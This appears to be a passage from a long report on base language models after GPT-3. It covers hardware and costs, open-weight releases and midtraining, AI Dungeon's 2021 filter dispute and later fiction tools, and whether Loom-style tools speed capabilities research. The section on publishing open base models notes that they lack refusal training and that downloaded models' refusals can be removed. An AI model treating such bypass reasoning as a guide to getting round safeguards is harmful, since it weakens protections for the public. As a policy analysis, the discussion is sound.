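| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
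| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

The smallest of these fits on a good gaming computer. West and Potts ran the 70-billion-parameter models at 8 bits on four RTX A6000 professional workstation cards with 48 GB each. The largest Llama needs a data centre machine. A common type has eight H100 processors with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, which holds the model at 8 bits with 235 GB to spare. At 16 bits, the model needs two such machines.

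Part of the spare memory holds the model's internal record of the text so far. In the largest Llama, each token adds about half a megabyte to this record, so a 10,000-token story takes roughly 5 GB. Five completions branching from the same passage can share its record, so the software only has to store their new tokens separately.

Renting a machine for exclusive use is expensive because it costs as much when idle as when busy. Suppose someone spends an hour in Loom and generates five completions of 100 tokens at each of 50 branch points, from a prompt that averages 2,000 tokens. The model processes 100,000 tokens of prompt and writes 25,000 more. The session would have cost 25 cents at davinci-002's price of $2 per million tokens, or $2.50 at the $20 per million that OpenAI was charging for the original davinci when it announced that model's shutdown. If eight H100s rent for $20 an hour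 (an invented but realistic price), using them to run a much better model for that hour costs eight times as much as the original davinci.

Most people therefore need a company that runs the model for many customers and charges by the token. Hyperbolic, a cloud computing company, hosted the base version of the largest Llama model this way in 2025. A host can drop an unpopular model, as OpenAI did, but another company can then host it, or a group of users can rent a machine to run it.

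Training such a model further takes far more memory than running it. A commenter on *Impressions from base-GPT-4* estimated 16 bytes for each parameter, which covers the parameter and the numbers the training program uses to adjust it. For the largest Llama, that comes to about 6.5 terabytes, or the memory of 81 H100s. The commenter put the minimum at about 100 H100s, to leave room for the text being processed.

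Branwen replied that companies were already offering lighter training methods, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. OpenAI apparently did the same in its service without telling most customers the details. He considered that service unfit for research that depends on thoroughly changing a model, or on showing that training can't teach it something. With Llama, researchers can at least find out exactly what the training did.

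### Open weights don't always include the base model

A developer can publish a chat model's weights and keep the base model private. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, releasing only the post-trained versions.

Several other developers have released base models more freely. Meta published both versions of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with DeepSeek-V3 that December. In July 2025, two more Chinese companies published large base models, Moonshot AI with Kimi K2 and Z.ai with GLM-4.5. The French company Mistral included a base model with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

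Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so it needs even more memory than the largest Llama. Like DeepSeek-V3, it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation to run once it is loaded. This suits a host with many customers better than someone with one machine at home.

A developer that has released base models before may not release a base version of its next model, so people choosing a model for Loom should look for a separate download labelled "base" or "pretrained". They can't rely on rankings of open-weight models, which mostly compare chat versions.

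### Is a recent base model still a pure text predictor?

The label "base" on a downloadable model doesn't specify what text the model was trained on. Many developers now finish pretraining with a smaller mixture of selected text, a stage they often call midtraining. The model still counts as a base model because it learns only to predict the next token, but some of the selected text resembles post-training data.

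Olmo 3 is the best-documented example. The Allen Institute for AI filled much of the model's second pretraining mixture with mathematics and code. It also added questions with answers, examples of an assistant following instructions, and solutions with written-out reasoning generated by other models. All this improves the model's test scores and prepares it for later training.

The second mixture is only about 1.6% of the total, but it comes near the end, when little remains to dilute its effect. The consequences for a Loom user depend on the prompt. Take the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, which GPT-3 continued with more requests. Suppose a model without midtraining treats such a line as part of a conversation with an assistant 10% of the time, and as some other document 90% of the time. If an answer follows in 98% of the conversations and 10% of the other documents,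 the chance of an answer is

$$0.1 \times 0.98 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 19\%$$

In an invented example, if midtraining raises the share of conversations to 60%, the chance of an answer rises to about 63%. The model then looks much more like an assistant, although nobody has trained it on human preferences. Such conversations hardly ever start with three pages of a novel, so midtraining should affect the continuation of those pages much less. Loom users who write a full opening are probably less affected than those who type a question.

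A base model can also pick up a chat model's style from ordinary pretraining, because web pages from after 2022 contain a lot of ChatGPT's writing. The user's prompt can introduce it too. janus noticed that GPT-4's base model often became repetitive when the prompt contained text from a post-trained model, so pasting a chatbot's draft into Loom may bring back the sameness the user was trying to avoid.

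Olmo's base model still produced far more varied text than its post-trained models did. However, Karouzos and colleagues started their measurements after midtraining, so they can't show whether midtraining had already removed some variety. Someone could test this fairly easily, because the Allen Institute for AI also publishes versions saved during pretraining. Writers who want a model from before midtraining can use these versions too, but they can process much less text at once because the developers extended that limit last.

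To avoid ChatGPT's influence completely, a user needs a model whose training data ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. davinci-002 met this requirement because its data ended in September 2021. AI as Normal Technology recommended BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that a large international group of researchers published in July 2022. BLOOM is still available, and at 8 bits it would fit on three H100s with some memory left over, but it is much weaker than newer models.

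### Are open base models too dangerous to publish?

A base model hasn't had the post-training that usually teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. If it is given the opening of a document about making a weapon, it will try to continue the document. *Escalation Risks* therefore expected GPT-4's base model to be less careful about safety.

Open weights make this more serious because nobody can monitor their use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected, while published weights remain available permanently. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they restrict access to weights partly to prevent misuse.

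Supporters of open base models can reply that the missing refusals matter less than they seem, because a base model isn't trained to help anyone either. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, untrained people answered far fewer questions correctly with davinci than with its post-trained relative, and someone looking for dangerous instructions would face the same difficulty. They would also have to work out which of the model's confident statements were true, possibly at some risk to themselves. These difficulties protect against careless and inexperienced people much more than against experts.

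If the developer publishes the chat model's weights, withholding the base model probably adds little safety. Users control a downloadable model completely, so its refusals are not a dependable barrier, and the dangerous knowledge comes from pretraining, which both versions share. Developers can try to leave the most hazardous material out of the training text, which would make both versions safer without necessarily narrowing the style or subjects of their fiction.

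The reply is persuasive for the models that Loom users have lost. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3's base models to the public for years, and cited computing capacity and declining use when it closed them. The reply is less persuasive for the base version of a leading model in 2026, which could be a much more capable assistant to someone who knows how to prompt it. Developers can't test every such use in advance, and a mistake would be permanent.

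Even then, a company could keep the weights private and offer the base model on its own computers, where it can check what people ask for. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, and on a small scale with GPT-4. The risk of misuse is therefore a good argument against publishing the weights of a very capable base model, but a weaker one against letting approved researchers use it under supervision. Axios notes that researchers also see limited access as bad for safety, since it can hamper independent evaluation of how models behave.

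### How much have open models replaced?

Open models are a clear improvement for people who miss GPT-3. The largest Llama can process about 128,000 tokens at once, over 60 times as many as GPT-3, so a whole research paper and its discussion fit into one prompt. It almost certainly contains more knowledge than code-davinci-002 did. It is harder to say whether it is better to write with, since some people valued code-davinci-002 for a strangeness that no standard test measures.

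It is also hard to say whether open models have caught up with GPT-4's base model. Few people have been able to use both, and OpenAI's control over the outputs has limited what they could publish. A fair test would give the same openings to both and have readers compare the completions without knowing which model wrote them.

The best closed models of 2026 have no public base version. Kees and janus hoped that researchers would get more from simulators as these improved, but independent researchers can only use simulators as good as the best open release. Staff at the companies that train the closed models can presumably use better ones, and those companies also do capabilities research.

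Cost is less of an obstacle when enough people want the same model to keep a host in business. A single researcher who needs the largest models at any hour will pay much more than GPT-3 ever cost to use. For practising with Loom, a 7-billion-parameter model can run on a home computer. This is free after the hardware and keeps notes private, but the user will have to discard more of the model's completions.

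For experiments, open models are better than anything OpenAI offered, because a researcher can record the exact version, publish it with the results and expect that others can still run it years later. Olmo 3 is the best for studying what each stage of training does, because its developers also publish the training data. For serious writing or research in Loom, a larger base model is probably worth the extra cost and the uncertainty about what went into its last months of training.

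## Is there a market for tools that continue a writer's text?

People pay for software that continues their stories, and some did before ChatGPT existed. Most of them write fiction or play text games. The companies that serve them started with base models but now mostly use chat models, often retrained for fiction. The best-known products are AI Dungeon, where this way of working began; NovelAI, a story editor; and Sudowrite, which is marketed to novelists.

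### How writers use the three products

AI Dungeon still works much as it did when janus played it. The player types an action or a passage of the story, then retries or edits what the model adds, or asks for more. Standing notes give the model instructions, such as whose dialogue not to write. The company also sells longer context. According to its 2026 player guide, *AI Models and their Differences*, someone using DeepSeek V4 Flash for free gets about 2,000 tokens of context, roughly what GPT-3 could process in 2020. The most expensive subscriptions give 128,000.

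NovelAI is the closest of the three to Loom. The user writes in an ordinary text editor and the model continues the document. According to an unofficial glossary by Aedial, redoing a continuation, or undoing it and then editing, creates a new branch of the story. Users can also view the ten most likely tokens at any point and adjust how the software discards unlikely ones. NovelAI's *Kevin's Sampling Laboratory* explains these settings in detail.

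Sudowrite's Write button continues a manuscript and shows each suggestion on a card, and the writer can insert the ones they want. The Rewrite button produces new versions of a selected passage, and Draft writes a whole chapter from planned scenes. The writer keeps characters, setting and outline in a "Story Bible", which the model uses.

### The AI Dungeon filter dispute

In early 2021 Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, got all its language models from OpenAI. Some players were using the game to produce sexual stories about children. In a later apology, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it noticed that players had published such stories and then contacted OpenAI. But Wired reported in May 2021, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, that OpenAI discovered the stories through a new monitoring system and asked Latitude to act immediately.

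By Latitude's account, OpenAI gave it a choice between building a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's own, which also blocked sex in general and fantasy violence. Latitude believed OpenAI might otherwise cut it off, so it built one in a hurry. It began testing the filter on 26 April without telling anyone, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, and players started getting the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." According to the Wired report, some complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning.

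Latitude's software also banned people automatically, sometimes wrongly, and its staff read private stories to comply with OpenAI's policy. A researcher quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* said almost half of users had sexual or otherwise adult stories. The figure comes from one outsider, but it helps explain why human review upset so many people.

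Some of the banned players hadn't written the offending text. Community members found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's base model contained such material too. So the game could start an illegal scene by itself, and the player would be blamed. Anyone who steers a base model under a provider's content rules runs this risk, because the finished text doesn't show who wrote which sentence.

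On 27 May Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 clippings from players' stories on the forum 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor labelling data for an OpenAI supplier. Some of that data came from AI Dungeon, and Latitude says OpenAI had shared it without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

Latitude stopped reading private stories that August. It also agreed with OpenAI to use its own models for any request that triggered OpenAI's filter (Techdirt, *Content Moderation Case Study*, 2021). By the end of the year it had switched from OpenAI to a cheaper supplier, AI21 Labs, supplemented by open models. Its current policy is never to moderate unpublished single-player stories (AI Dungeon, *How does content moderation work?*).

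Latitude also had a financial reason to leave OpenAI. Its chief executive, Nick Walton, told CNBC, in an article reposted by Newsio, that the company spent nearly $200,000 a month on OpenAI's models and Amazon's servers at its 2021 peak. After the switch, its AI bills fell below $100,000. Plushcap's *AI21 Labs Latitude Case Study* summarizes AI21's version of events, in which the two obstacles were OpenAI's creative restrictions and its prices. AI21 had an obvious interest in that version, but Latitude's apology confirms the problem with restrictions, and Walton's figures confirm the problem with prices.

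### From the dispute to NovelAI

Anlatan announced NovelAI on 28 April 2021, two days after the filter appeared, and opened it to users in June. *NovelAI*, a review by AI Apps for Authors, says the product came out of the scandal and presents its encryption of users' stories as the response. Two days is too short to design a product, so the founders may already have been planning one. The dispute certainly brought them customers. CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing power, reports that NovelAI grew from nothing to 40,000 users in three months, and that newcomers could load their old story files and continue them.

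NovelAI runs every model itself, so no provider can impose a filter on its users overnight. NovelAI's *Models*, the company's own list, shows where each one came from:

| Model | Released | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Calliope | mid-2021 | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters (base) |
| Sigurd | June 2021 | GPT-J, 6 billion (base) |
| Euterpe | January 2022 | Fairseq, 13 billion (base) |
| Krake | March 2022 | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion (base) |
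| Clio | May 2023 | NovelAI's own, 3 billion |
| Kayra | July 2023 | NovelAI's own, 13 billion |
| Erato | September 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion (base) |
| GLM-4.5, then GLM-4.6 | autumn 2025 | Used as released, 355 billion (chat) |
| Xialong | March 2026 | GLM-4.6, 355 billion (chat) |

A base model trained further on fiction is still a text predictor, and the amount of this training has grown. NovelAI trained Sigurd on 300 million tokens of fiction and Erato on hundreds of billions, which it says took more computation than training Kayra from scratch. This is plausible because computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Training Kayra, which has 13 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens took about as much computation as training a model of Erato's size on 300 billion.

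Xialong breaks this pattern because it starts from a chat model. Z.ai had published a base version of the earlier GLM-4.5, but NovelAI chose the newer GLM-4.6 and tried to make its output more varied through further training. NovelAI advertises "genuinely different outcomes on retries" and more varied character names. In its announcement, reprinted in the unofficial company profile *NovelAI* (2026), it claims that Xialong lacks the "collapsed token probability space" of models trained with reinforcement learning. The Japanese version of the announcement adds that NovelAI itself used reinforcement learning to stop the model repeating earlier parts of a story. Both statements can be true, since penalizing repetition within a story need not make separate stories more alike.

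Nobody outside the company appears to have checked whether Xialong's stories vary as much as Erato's. The comparison of 16 answers that Karouzos and colleagues applied to Olmo would be a simple way to test this.

### The other two move to chat models

AI Dungeon went through a similar change. In 2024 its paying players could choose a model from AI21, Mixtral or ChatGPT, according to AI Dungeon's *About our Premium AI Models*. Free players could still use Griffin, which ran on the base model GPT-J. *About our Basic AI Models* calls Griffin one of the game's "more unexpected models".

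By 2026 Latitude had built two of its small models, Muse and Wayfarer Small 2, on a Mistral base model. It built the larger Harbinger, Hearthfire, Nova and Equinox on chat models. Even Muse is no longer a base model, because Latitude trained it on stories written by other models and then used preference tuning to reduce clichés. The guide for players calls Google's Gemma 31B "a base Google model" only in the sense that Latitude hasn't modified it. The technical details list the instruction-following version.

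Players have to work around the change. A base model automatically finishes an incomplete sentence, but one of the models, Madness, tends not to. The guide recommends adding an instruction to write what would happen "if the text didn't stop", but notes that this doesn't always work. AI Dungeon also offers a setting that switches randomly between models, partly to reduce repetition. This restores some variety even if no single model's output is varied.

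Sudowrite sells access to dozens of general chat models and has also built its own. In March 2025 it launched Muse (unrelated to AI Dungeon's Muse), a system in which several AI agents plan, write and revise a chapter. The company did not disclose the underlying model. Three months later it claimed in *Introducing Muse 1.5* (2025) that users in blind tests liked the new version's output twice as often as that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

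Claude 3.7 Sonnet nevertheless remained a favorite, and Sudowrite's "Excellent" setting ran on it. When Anthropic retired the model in February 2026, Sudowrite told customers in *Model Extensions & Bug Fixes* (2026) that it had arranged to keep it until 28 April. Sudowrite then replaced it with an in-house model called Ballad. Writers found that Ballad repeated scenes, drifted out of the chosen tense and toned down love scenes. Sudowrite announced a corrected version on 2 June in *Even More Excellent Prose* (2026). So five years after the AI Dungeon dispute, a provider's decision could still change how a novelist's tool wrote partway through a book, though Sudowrite's customers had more than two months' warning.

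### How many people pay?

All the available figures are unaudited and come from the companies, their suppliers or outside estimates. The companies are private and don't publish accounts as listed firms do.

AI Dungeon, Latitude's first product, had about 100,000 users within a week and a million within a month, according to AI21 Labs. Lee's undated podcast page, *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*, gives 1.5 million users and 150,000 new players a month. In its description of a newer game, reproduced in AppGoblin's *Voyage*, Latitude now claims over 20 million downloads. But someone who downloads a game may play it only once. AppGoblin's *AI Dungeon* estimates that the iPhone version had only about 40,000 monthly users in May 2026 and earned less than $10,000 a month. That estimate excludes Android and the website, where many subscribers may pay,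 so it is a poor guide to Latitude's total revenue.

Wrtn, a newer entrant from South Korea, has the largest reported revenue. Its apps let anime and game fans take part in stories with AI characters. The company told Osawa, a reporter at The Information, that its two apps earn more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 monthly users. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Wrtn's revenue rose from $2.2 million in 2024 to $33 million in 2025.

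| Product | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | over 20 million downloads | company's claim |
| AI Dungeon, iPhone only | about 40,000 monthly users | estimate |
| NovelAI | 40,000 users after three months, 2021 | supplier's claim |
| Wrtn's two apps | over $8 million a month, 2026 | company's claim |
| Wrtn | $33 million in 2025 | estimate |

Sudowrite charges $10, $22 or $44 a month, according to AI Unpacker's *Sudowrite Review*. Wrtn's users pay at least $16 a month on average, about what a video subscription costs, so people evidently will pay for interactive fiction. But Wrtn mostly sells conversations with characters rather than continuations of a writer's prose, so its success is weak evidence of demand for tools like Loom.

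The same problem affects the broadest usage data. *State of AI* (2026) analyzes over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and finds an "outsized popularity of creative roleplay". But a few devoted players can account for many of these tokens, because every request includes the story so far, as in Loom. A story that grows by 300 tokens at each of 100 turns ends up with 30,000 tokens, but the requests contain almost 1.5 million tokens of earlier text.

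Some of this demand is for tools that allow content chatbots refuse, more than for control over the text. NovelAI grew out of a dispute about censorship, and Sudowrite promoted Ballad in its June 2026 notes as less likely to refuse explicit scenes. Big chat companies have left that market partly open. AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) that OpenAI put those plans on hold indefinitely in March 2026. A novelist who switches to a specialist tool because a chatbot refused a scene may have no interest in branches or token probabilities.

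### A lasting demand for control, or a niche that chat is absorbing?

The product changes support both readings. The best evidence that writers still want to retry and select comes from complaints about price. After Ballad 1.1 came out, users told Sudowrite that generating several Write cards cost too much. People who took the first suggestion would have had little reason to complain. The company cut the cost by up to 70%, according to Sudowrite's *Opus 4.8, New Plugin Editor, Free Excellent Friday(!?) & More*, so at the full discount five cards cost as much as one and a half did before.

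NovelAI's choices also suggest that there is a market for these tools. In *Anniversary 2024* (2024), the company was looking forward to AetherRoom, a separate product for chatting with AI companions, but it cancelled AetherRoom in 2026 to concentrate on its story editor. The company said AetherRoom had grown too large and slowed other work, so the cancellation doesn't show that customers preferred the editor. NovelAI also says the datasets it built for AetherRoom now help improve its text models.

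Sudowrite has moved furthest towards chat. In May 2026, it introduced a chat assistant that can edit a manuscript, create documents, run Write and Rewrite itself, and propose a multi-step plan for approval (*Your Personal Writing Partner Has Arrived*, 2026). A novelist can now describe a problem and let the assistant continue or rewrite the text, which is very close to the automated assistant that Kees and janus wanted to avoid.

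In August 2025 Sudowrite (2025) was testing another feature, My Voice, which trained a model on as little as 1,000 words of an author's own prose. A year later the company's notes, collected in Releasebot's *Sudowrite Release Notes* (2026), listed it as "retired", while Sudowrite was adding new general chat models within days of their release. But the same notes report that Rewrite moved from Claude to Ballad in September 2026, and that authors were then 20% more likely to use the result. Sudowrite gave no starting rate, so the rise could be from 50% to 60% or from 10% to 12%. Either would suggest that specialist models are still useful.

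Latitude has put its newest effort into Voyage, a role-playing game platform. *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, a press release from April 2026, describes a game in which fixed rules track health, money and relationships so that the model can't invent them. These rules give players a more dependable world but make the text less open to rewriting.

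Companies may also sell variety as a feature without the rest of the method. Deft, a newer company, changed its model's post-training to widen the range of its writing, and in the company's own tests the output was closer to human samples than that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. But according to Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing*, the user enters a prompt and picks from four formats, including company blogs and search-engine articles, rather than choosing a story's next paragraph.

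On balance, chat has replaced base models more than it has replaced the habit of retrying and editing. Writers still choose among continuations in 2026, and at least two companies find it worthwhile to improve that experience, though neither needs an unmodified base model. Erato is probably the closest to one that these products offer, but NovelAI has already trained it to write stories.

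## Could tools for alignment researchers also speed up capabilities research?

They could, and Kees and janus expected nearly every tool they built to have that potential. *Cyborgism* describes two ways it could happen. Somebody could train a model on records of a researcher's choices until the model makes those choices itself. Or capabilities researchers could start using the tools, which Kees and janus called "the weakest link in the cyborgism threat model". There is little sign that Loom has done much to speed up capabilities research in either way. But other researchers have automated the same kind of branching, apparently without drawing on Loom.

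### How a record of choices becomes training data

Take the invented lab notebook about a reward model that prefers long answers. At the first branch point, the researcher kept one of five completions, a proposal to pad good answers with repetition. That choice gives four comparisons, all with the same winner:

| Rejected completion | What a model could learn from the comparison |
|---|---|
| Interview the raters | Which of two reasonable tests to try first |
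| Retrain the reward model on answers of equal length | Prefer a cheap test to an expensive one |
| An advertisement for annotation software | Stay on the subject |
| The problem, restated | Propose something |

Any chat model has already learned the last two lessons, but the first two involve judgment about research, which is much harder for a developer to obtain.

To learn from such comparisons, a reward model gives each completion a score *r*. The training program assumes that the chance of a person preferring the kept completion is

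$$P(\text{kept over rejected}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{kept}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

and adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Lambert calls this kind of data the engine of preference fine-tuning. Nobody can write down exactly what people want from a model, so developers use comparisons as a stand-in.

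A researcher who spends 400 hours a year in Loom, at 20 branch points an hour, makes 8,000 choices. With five completions each time, that is 32,000 comparisons between the chosen completion and an alternative. A developer gets less information from them than the number suggests, because picking one of five completions carries at most 2.3 bits, while ranking all five carries up to 6.9. The record also doesn't show why the researcher passed over a completion. In the notebook example, the researcher bookmarked one of the two objections for later, but a program that counts every unselected completion as bad would learn to avoid that objection.

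Edits are more informative. When the researcher deleted the sentence claiming that the test had already worked, the tree recorded exactly which part was wrong. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked in a model's response and explain why, then used the resulting chains of improvements for fine-tuning. Loom users leave a similar record just by working, though without the explanations.

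At least one tool inspired by Loom was designed to use such records. JD-P's *MiniHF* describes software that lets a writer branch a text, pick the best completions and save the choices as a dataset. It also includes Weave, a program that searches the tree automatically and scores the branches with a second model, the evaluator. JD-P thinks choosing by hand is so tiring that "the user will always want to distill their judgment into a reward model". Kees and janus warned about this temptation in almost the same words.

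In practice, MiniHF stopped training its evaluator on users' judgments before the records of them were of much use. Early versions trained the evaluator on the user's ratings, but it needed many ratings before it helped. JD-P then switched to asking a general instruction-following model a yes-or-no question about each branch. In the documented version, the user's choices couldn't train the evaluator, although JD-P planned to add this. If the user trained the text generator against the evaluator for too long, the generator ended up writing only "yes".

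So a developer who wants to automate ordinary choices doesn't need a Loom user's records, but the same may not be true for expert judgment. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers fine-tuned a model to predict how experts would rate critiques of conceptual arguments. After training, the model agreed with the experts more closely, including on critiques it had not seen. Most of the improvement came from recognizing poor critiques, many of them written by models, and poor critiques are easier to recognize than excellent ones. The researchers see reward models as a next step.

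They are deliberately doing what Kees and janus wanted to avoid, in the hope that it will help alignment. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues for this, calling weak AI systems that improve alignment "extremely important". If alignment research is the task most worth automating, the commenter argues, then doing a great deal of it is a good way to automate it. People who agree would welcome a large archive of Loom trees. The danger is that a model trained to recognize sound arguments about alignment would probably also recognize sound arguments about how to train a stronger model.

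### Would alignment research gain more?

*Cyborgism* gives one reason to hope that a tool for developing arguments in prose might help alignment research more than capabilities research. Capabilities research is mostly trial and error, with quick experiments and more mathematics. Alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, and often has little contact with reality. Kees and janus note that this is less true of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs.

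Even if both fields use a tool, alignment can come out ahead. Suppose the tool makes alignment research *s*ₐ times as fast and capabilities research *s*꜀ times as fast. Dangerous AI then arrives sooner by a factor of *s*꜀, and the amount of alignment research finished by that time changes from *W* to *W*′:

$$\frac{W'}{W} = \frac{s_a}{s_c}$$

As an invented example, suppose thinking and writing take up 70% of the time in alignment research and 30% in capabilities research, and the tool halves this time. The third row below adds the time spent checking the tool's output, assumed to be a quarter of the original working time for alignment researchers and almost none for capabilities researchers.

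| Case | Alignment speedup | Capabilities speedup | Alignment research finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only alignment researchers use the tool | 1.54 | 1.00 | +54% |
| Everyone uses it | 1.54 | 1.18 | +31% |
| Everyone uses it, and alignment ideas are slow to check | 1.11 | 1.18 | −6% |

The third row is a serious possibility. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the best candidates for automation are kinds of alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. It presents conceptual research as harder, with the hope that automating the checkable kind first will help with the rest. Someone choosing among completions in Loom faces the same difficulty. A capabilities researcher can try five suggestions for a training run and keep whichever works, while an alignment researcher with five arguments about deceptive AI has to think each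 one through and may still pick a bad one.

The formula also leaves out everything that research tools don't speed up. If alignment and capabilities research both went twice as fast, the same amount of alignment research would get done before AI reached a given level of capability, but governments would have half as long to pass laws.

Kees and janus raise the strongest objection to the hopeful view. They think capabilities researchers make progress largely by trying things until something works, with little understanding of why, so these researchers could benefit a lot from thinking more clearly. *AI for AI safety* observes that alignment researchers can use the same general tools for coding, writing and brainstorming as everyone else. Capabilities researchers can likewise use tools built for alignment researchers, since a tree of completions works the same way whatever the text is about.

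In March 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that most people building tools for alignment researchers would not help alignment much. He did not object to weak AI tools in principle, and thought they might double the speed of research or, optimistically, multiply it by five to ten. But he thought most of the builders had almost no experience of the hard problems, so they would work on the wrong bottlenecks. He compared them to founders who sell equipment to biology labs without having worked in one, and guessed that such inexperience makes them about ten times less likely to build something really useful.

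In his own work, coding an experiment took hours to days, but working out which experiment was worth running took weeks to months. He also said that a shortage of random ideas was the least of his obstacles. A tool that mainly speeds up coding would therefore help a field that runs experiments all day more than it would help him.

Several replies defended the idea. One person already building tools had first spent six months on alignment research, and was aiming for a speedup of at least ten times. Another thought Wentworth was too harsh about inexperienced founders, and put the loss at 30–80% instead of 90%. A third said that people tend to keep thinking along the same lines, and that a stream of loosely related text, which Loom seems designed to produce, could help them change direction while still choosing where to go. I find this defence of Loom convincing, but it applies equally well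 to someone designing a more powerful model.

Another commenter thought tools for more abstract research were less dangerous, and would rather have an AI system think about mathematical theorems than about network designs or better planning. Wentworth's practical advice, to do the research first and then build for one person or a handful of people, could also limit the risk. A tool built for three alignment researchers' particular problems is less likely to help a capabilities team than a general-purpose text editor like Loom.

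### Did secrecy help?

Since Kees and janus couldn't be sure a tool would help only alignment research, they considered ways to keep tools within the alignment community. The mildest were to avoid public demonstrations and not release tools that worked as soon as someone installed them. If those measures seemed too weak, the builders would also keep the code private and, if necessary, restrict access or give up the project.

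They followed this plan only loosely. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, a reader asked for a video of an expert using Loom, and janus linked to one. janus added that the open-source version was old and difficult to use, that the newer versions were proprietary or not publicly accessible, and that anyone interested could message privately to ask for access. Conjecture had its own version, Bonsai, but the post showed only a screenshot of it, and readers who searched for it found nothing they could use. janus did not say why the newer versions were private, so the reason may have been commercial.

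By then it was late to keep the method secret. Reynolds and McDonell had described a branching interface in 2021, the original code was public, and other programmers later made versions that are much easier to install. Secrecy also fails if a single developer decides to publish. If ten teams can each build a tool and each has a 10% chance of publishing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Kees and janus knew about this problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

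Secrecy has serious drawbacks even when it succeeds. Kees and janus expected the barriers to work best when the methods did least to speed up research. An awkward program with no demonstration is unlikely to spread to capabilities researchers, but few alignment researchers will adopt it either. Restricting access also makes it harder to learn whether a tool works, because fewer people can test it or report problems.

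### The same tree without a person

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), published in May 2023, three months after *Cyborgism*, describes a method that looks a lot like Loom with the user removed. The model writes several possible next steps, called thoughts, then rates each one or votes on which is best. A search program continues from the best ones, and some versions return to an earlier branch when the current one looks hopeless. The researchers used the chat version of GPT-4 for both writing and judging, without human choices or further training.

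One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The model solved these shares of 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 7.3% |
| Write out the steps first | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 attempts with steps | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 attempts with steps, chosen by someone who knows the answer | 49% |
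| Tree, keeping one partial solution at each step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the attempts with written steps had already failed after the first equation, so choosing early saves far more than choosing among finished attempts. A Loom user gets more control by selecting one paragraph at a time for the same reason.

The writing test was even closer to Loom. The model wrote five plans for a short passage, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Some of the researchers compared the winning passages blind with ones written from a single plan. They judged the winning passage more coherent in 41 of 100 pairs, the single-plan passage in 21, and the two similar in the rest.

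A human can still be a better judge than the model. On small crosswords, the tree search got 60% of the words right but completed only four of 20 puzzles. Reliably picking the best position it reached would have raised that to seven. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct word because it was rare, taking "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a typing error. When the search couldn't go back to earlier branches, it got only 20% of the words right.

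This was a real gain in capabilities, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the method among ways to improve a model after training, though it notes that the method uses a lot of computation. The gain was much smaller on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. On a set of school mathematics problems, Yao and colleagues report a score of 90 for the tree method and 86 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The method has since reached instructional texts such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which presents it as a way to add planning to a model's reasoning and illustrates it with the same number puzzle.

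### Did Loom influence it?

Loom could have influenced Yao and colleagues, since the tool and the ideas behind it had been public for two years. But none of the 44 works they cite is about Loom or comes from janus. They trace their idea to Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began describing problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions in the 1950s. Chess programs had also searched trees for decades. The missing citation doesn't prove that nobody on the team had seen Loom, but they didn't need Loom to arrive at the idea.

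"Tree of Thoughts" discusses two other recent projects that search a tree of a model's outputs and have a model judge the branches. JD-P says that Weave turned out much like Tree of Thoughts, although MiniHF's developers had not read that paper, and that many people seemed to be having the same ideas at once. Of the projects discussed here, only MiniHF has a documented influence from Loom. Its documentation names Loom and explains what MiniHF was trying to improve.

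This is strong evidence for independent discovery, much as with step-by-step prompting. Several groups arrived at the method within months of one another, so hiding one interface would probably have delayed it by months at most. Loom therefore probably contributed very little to automated tree search.

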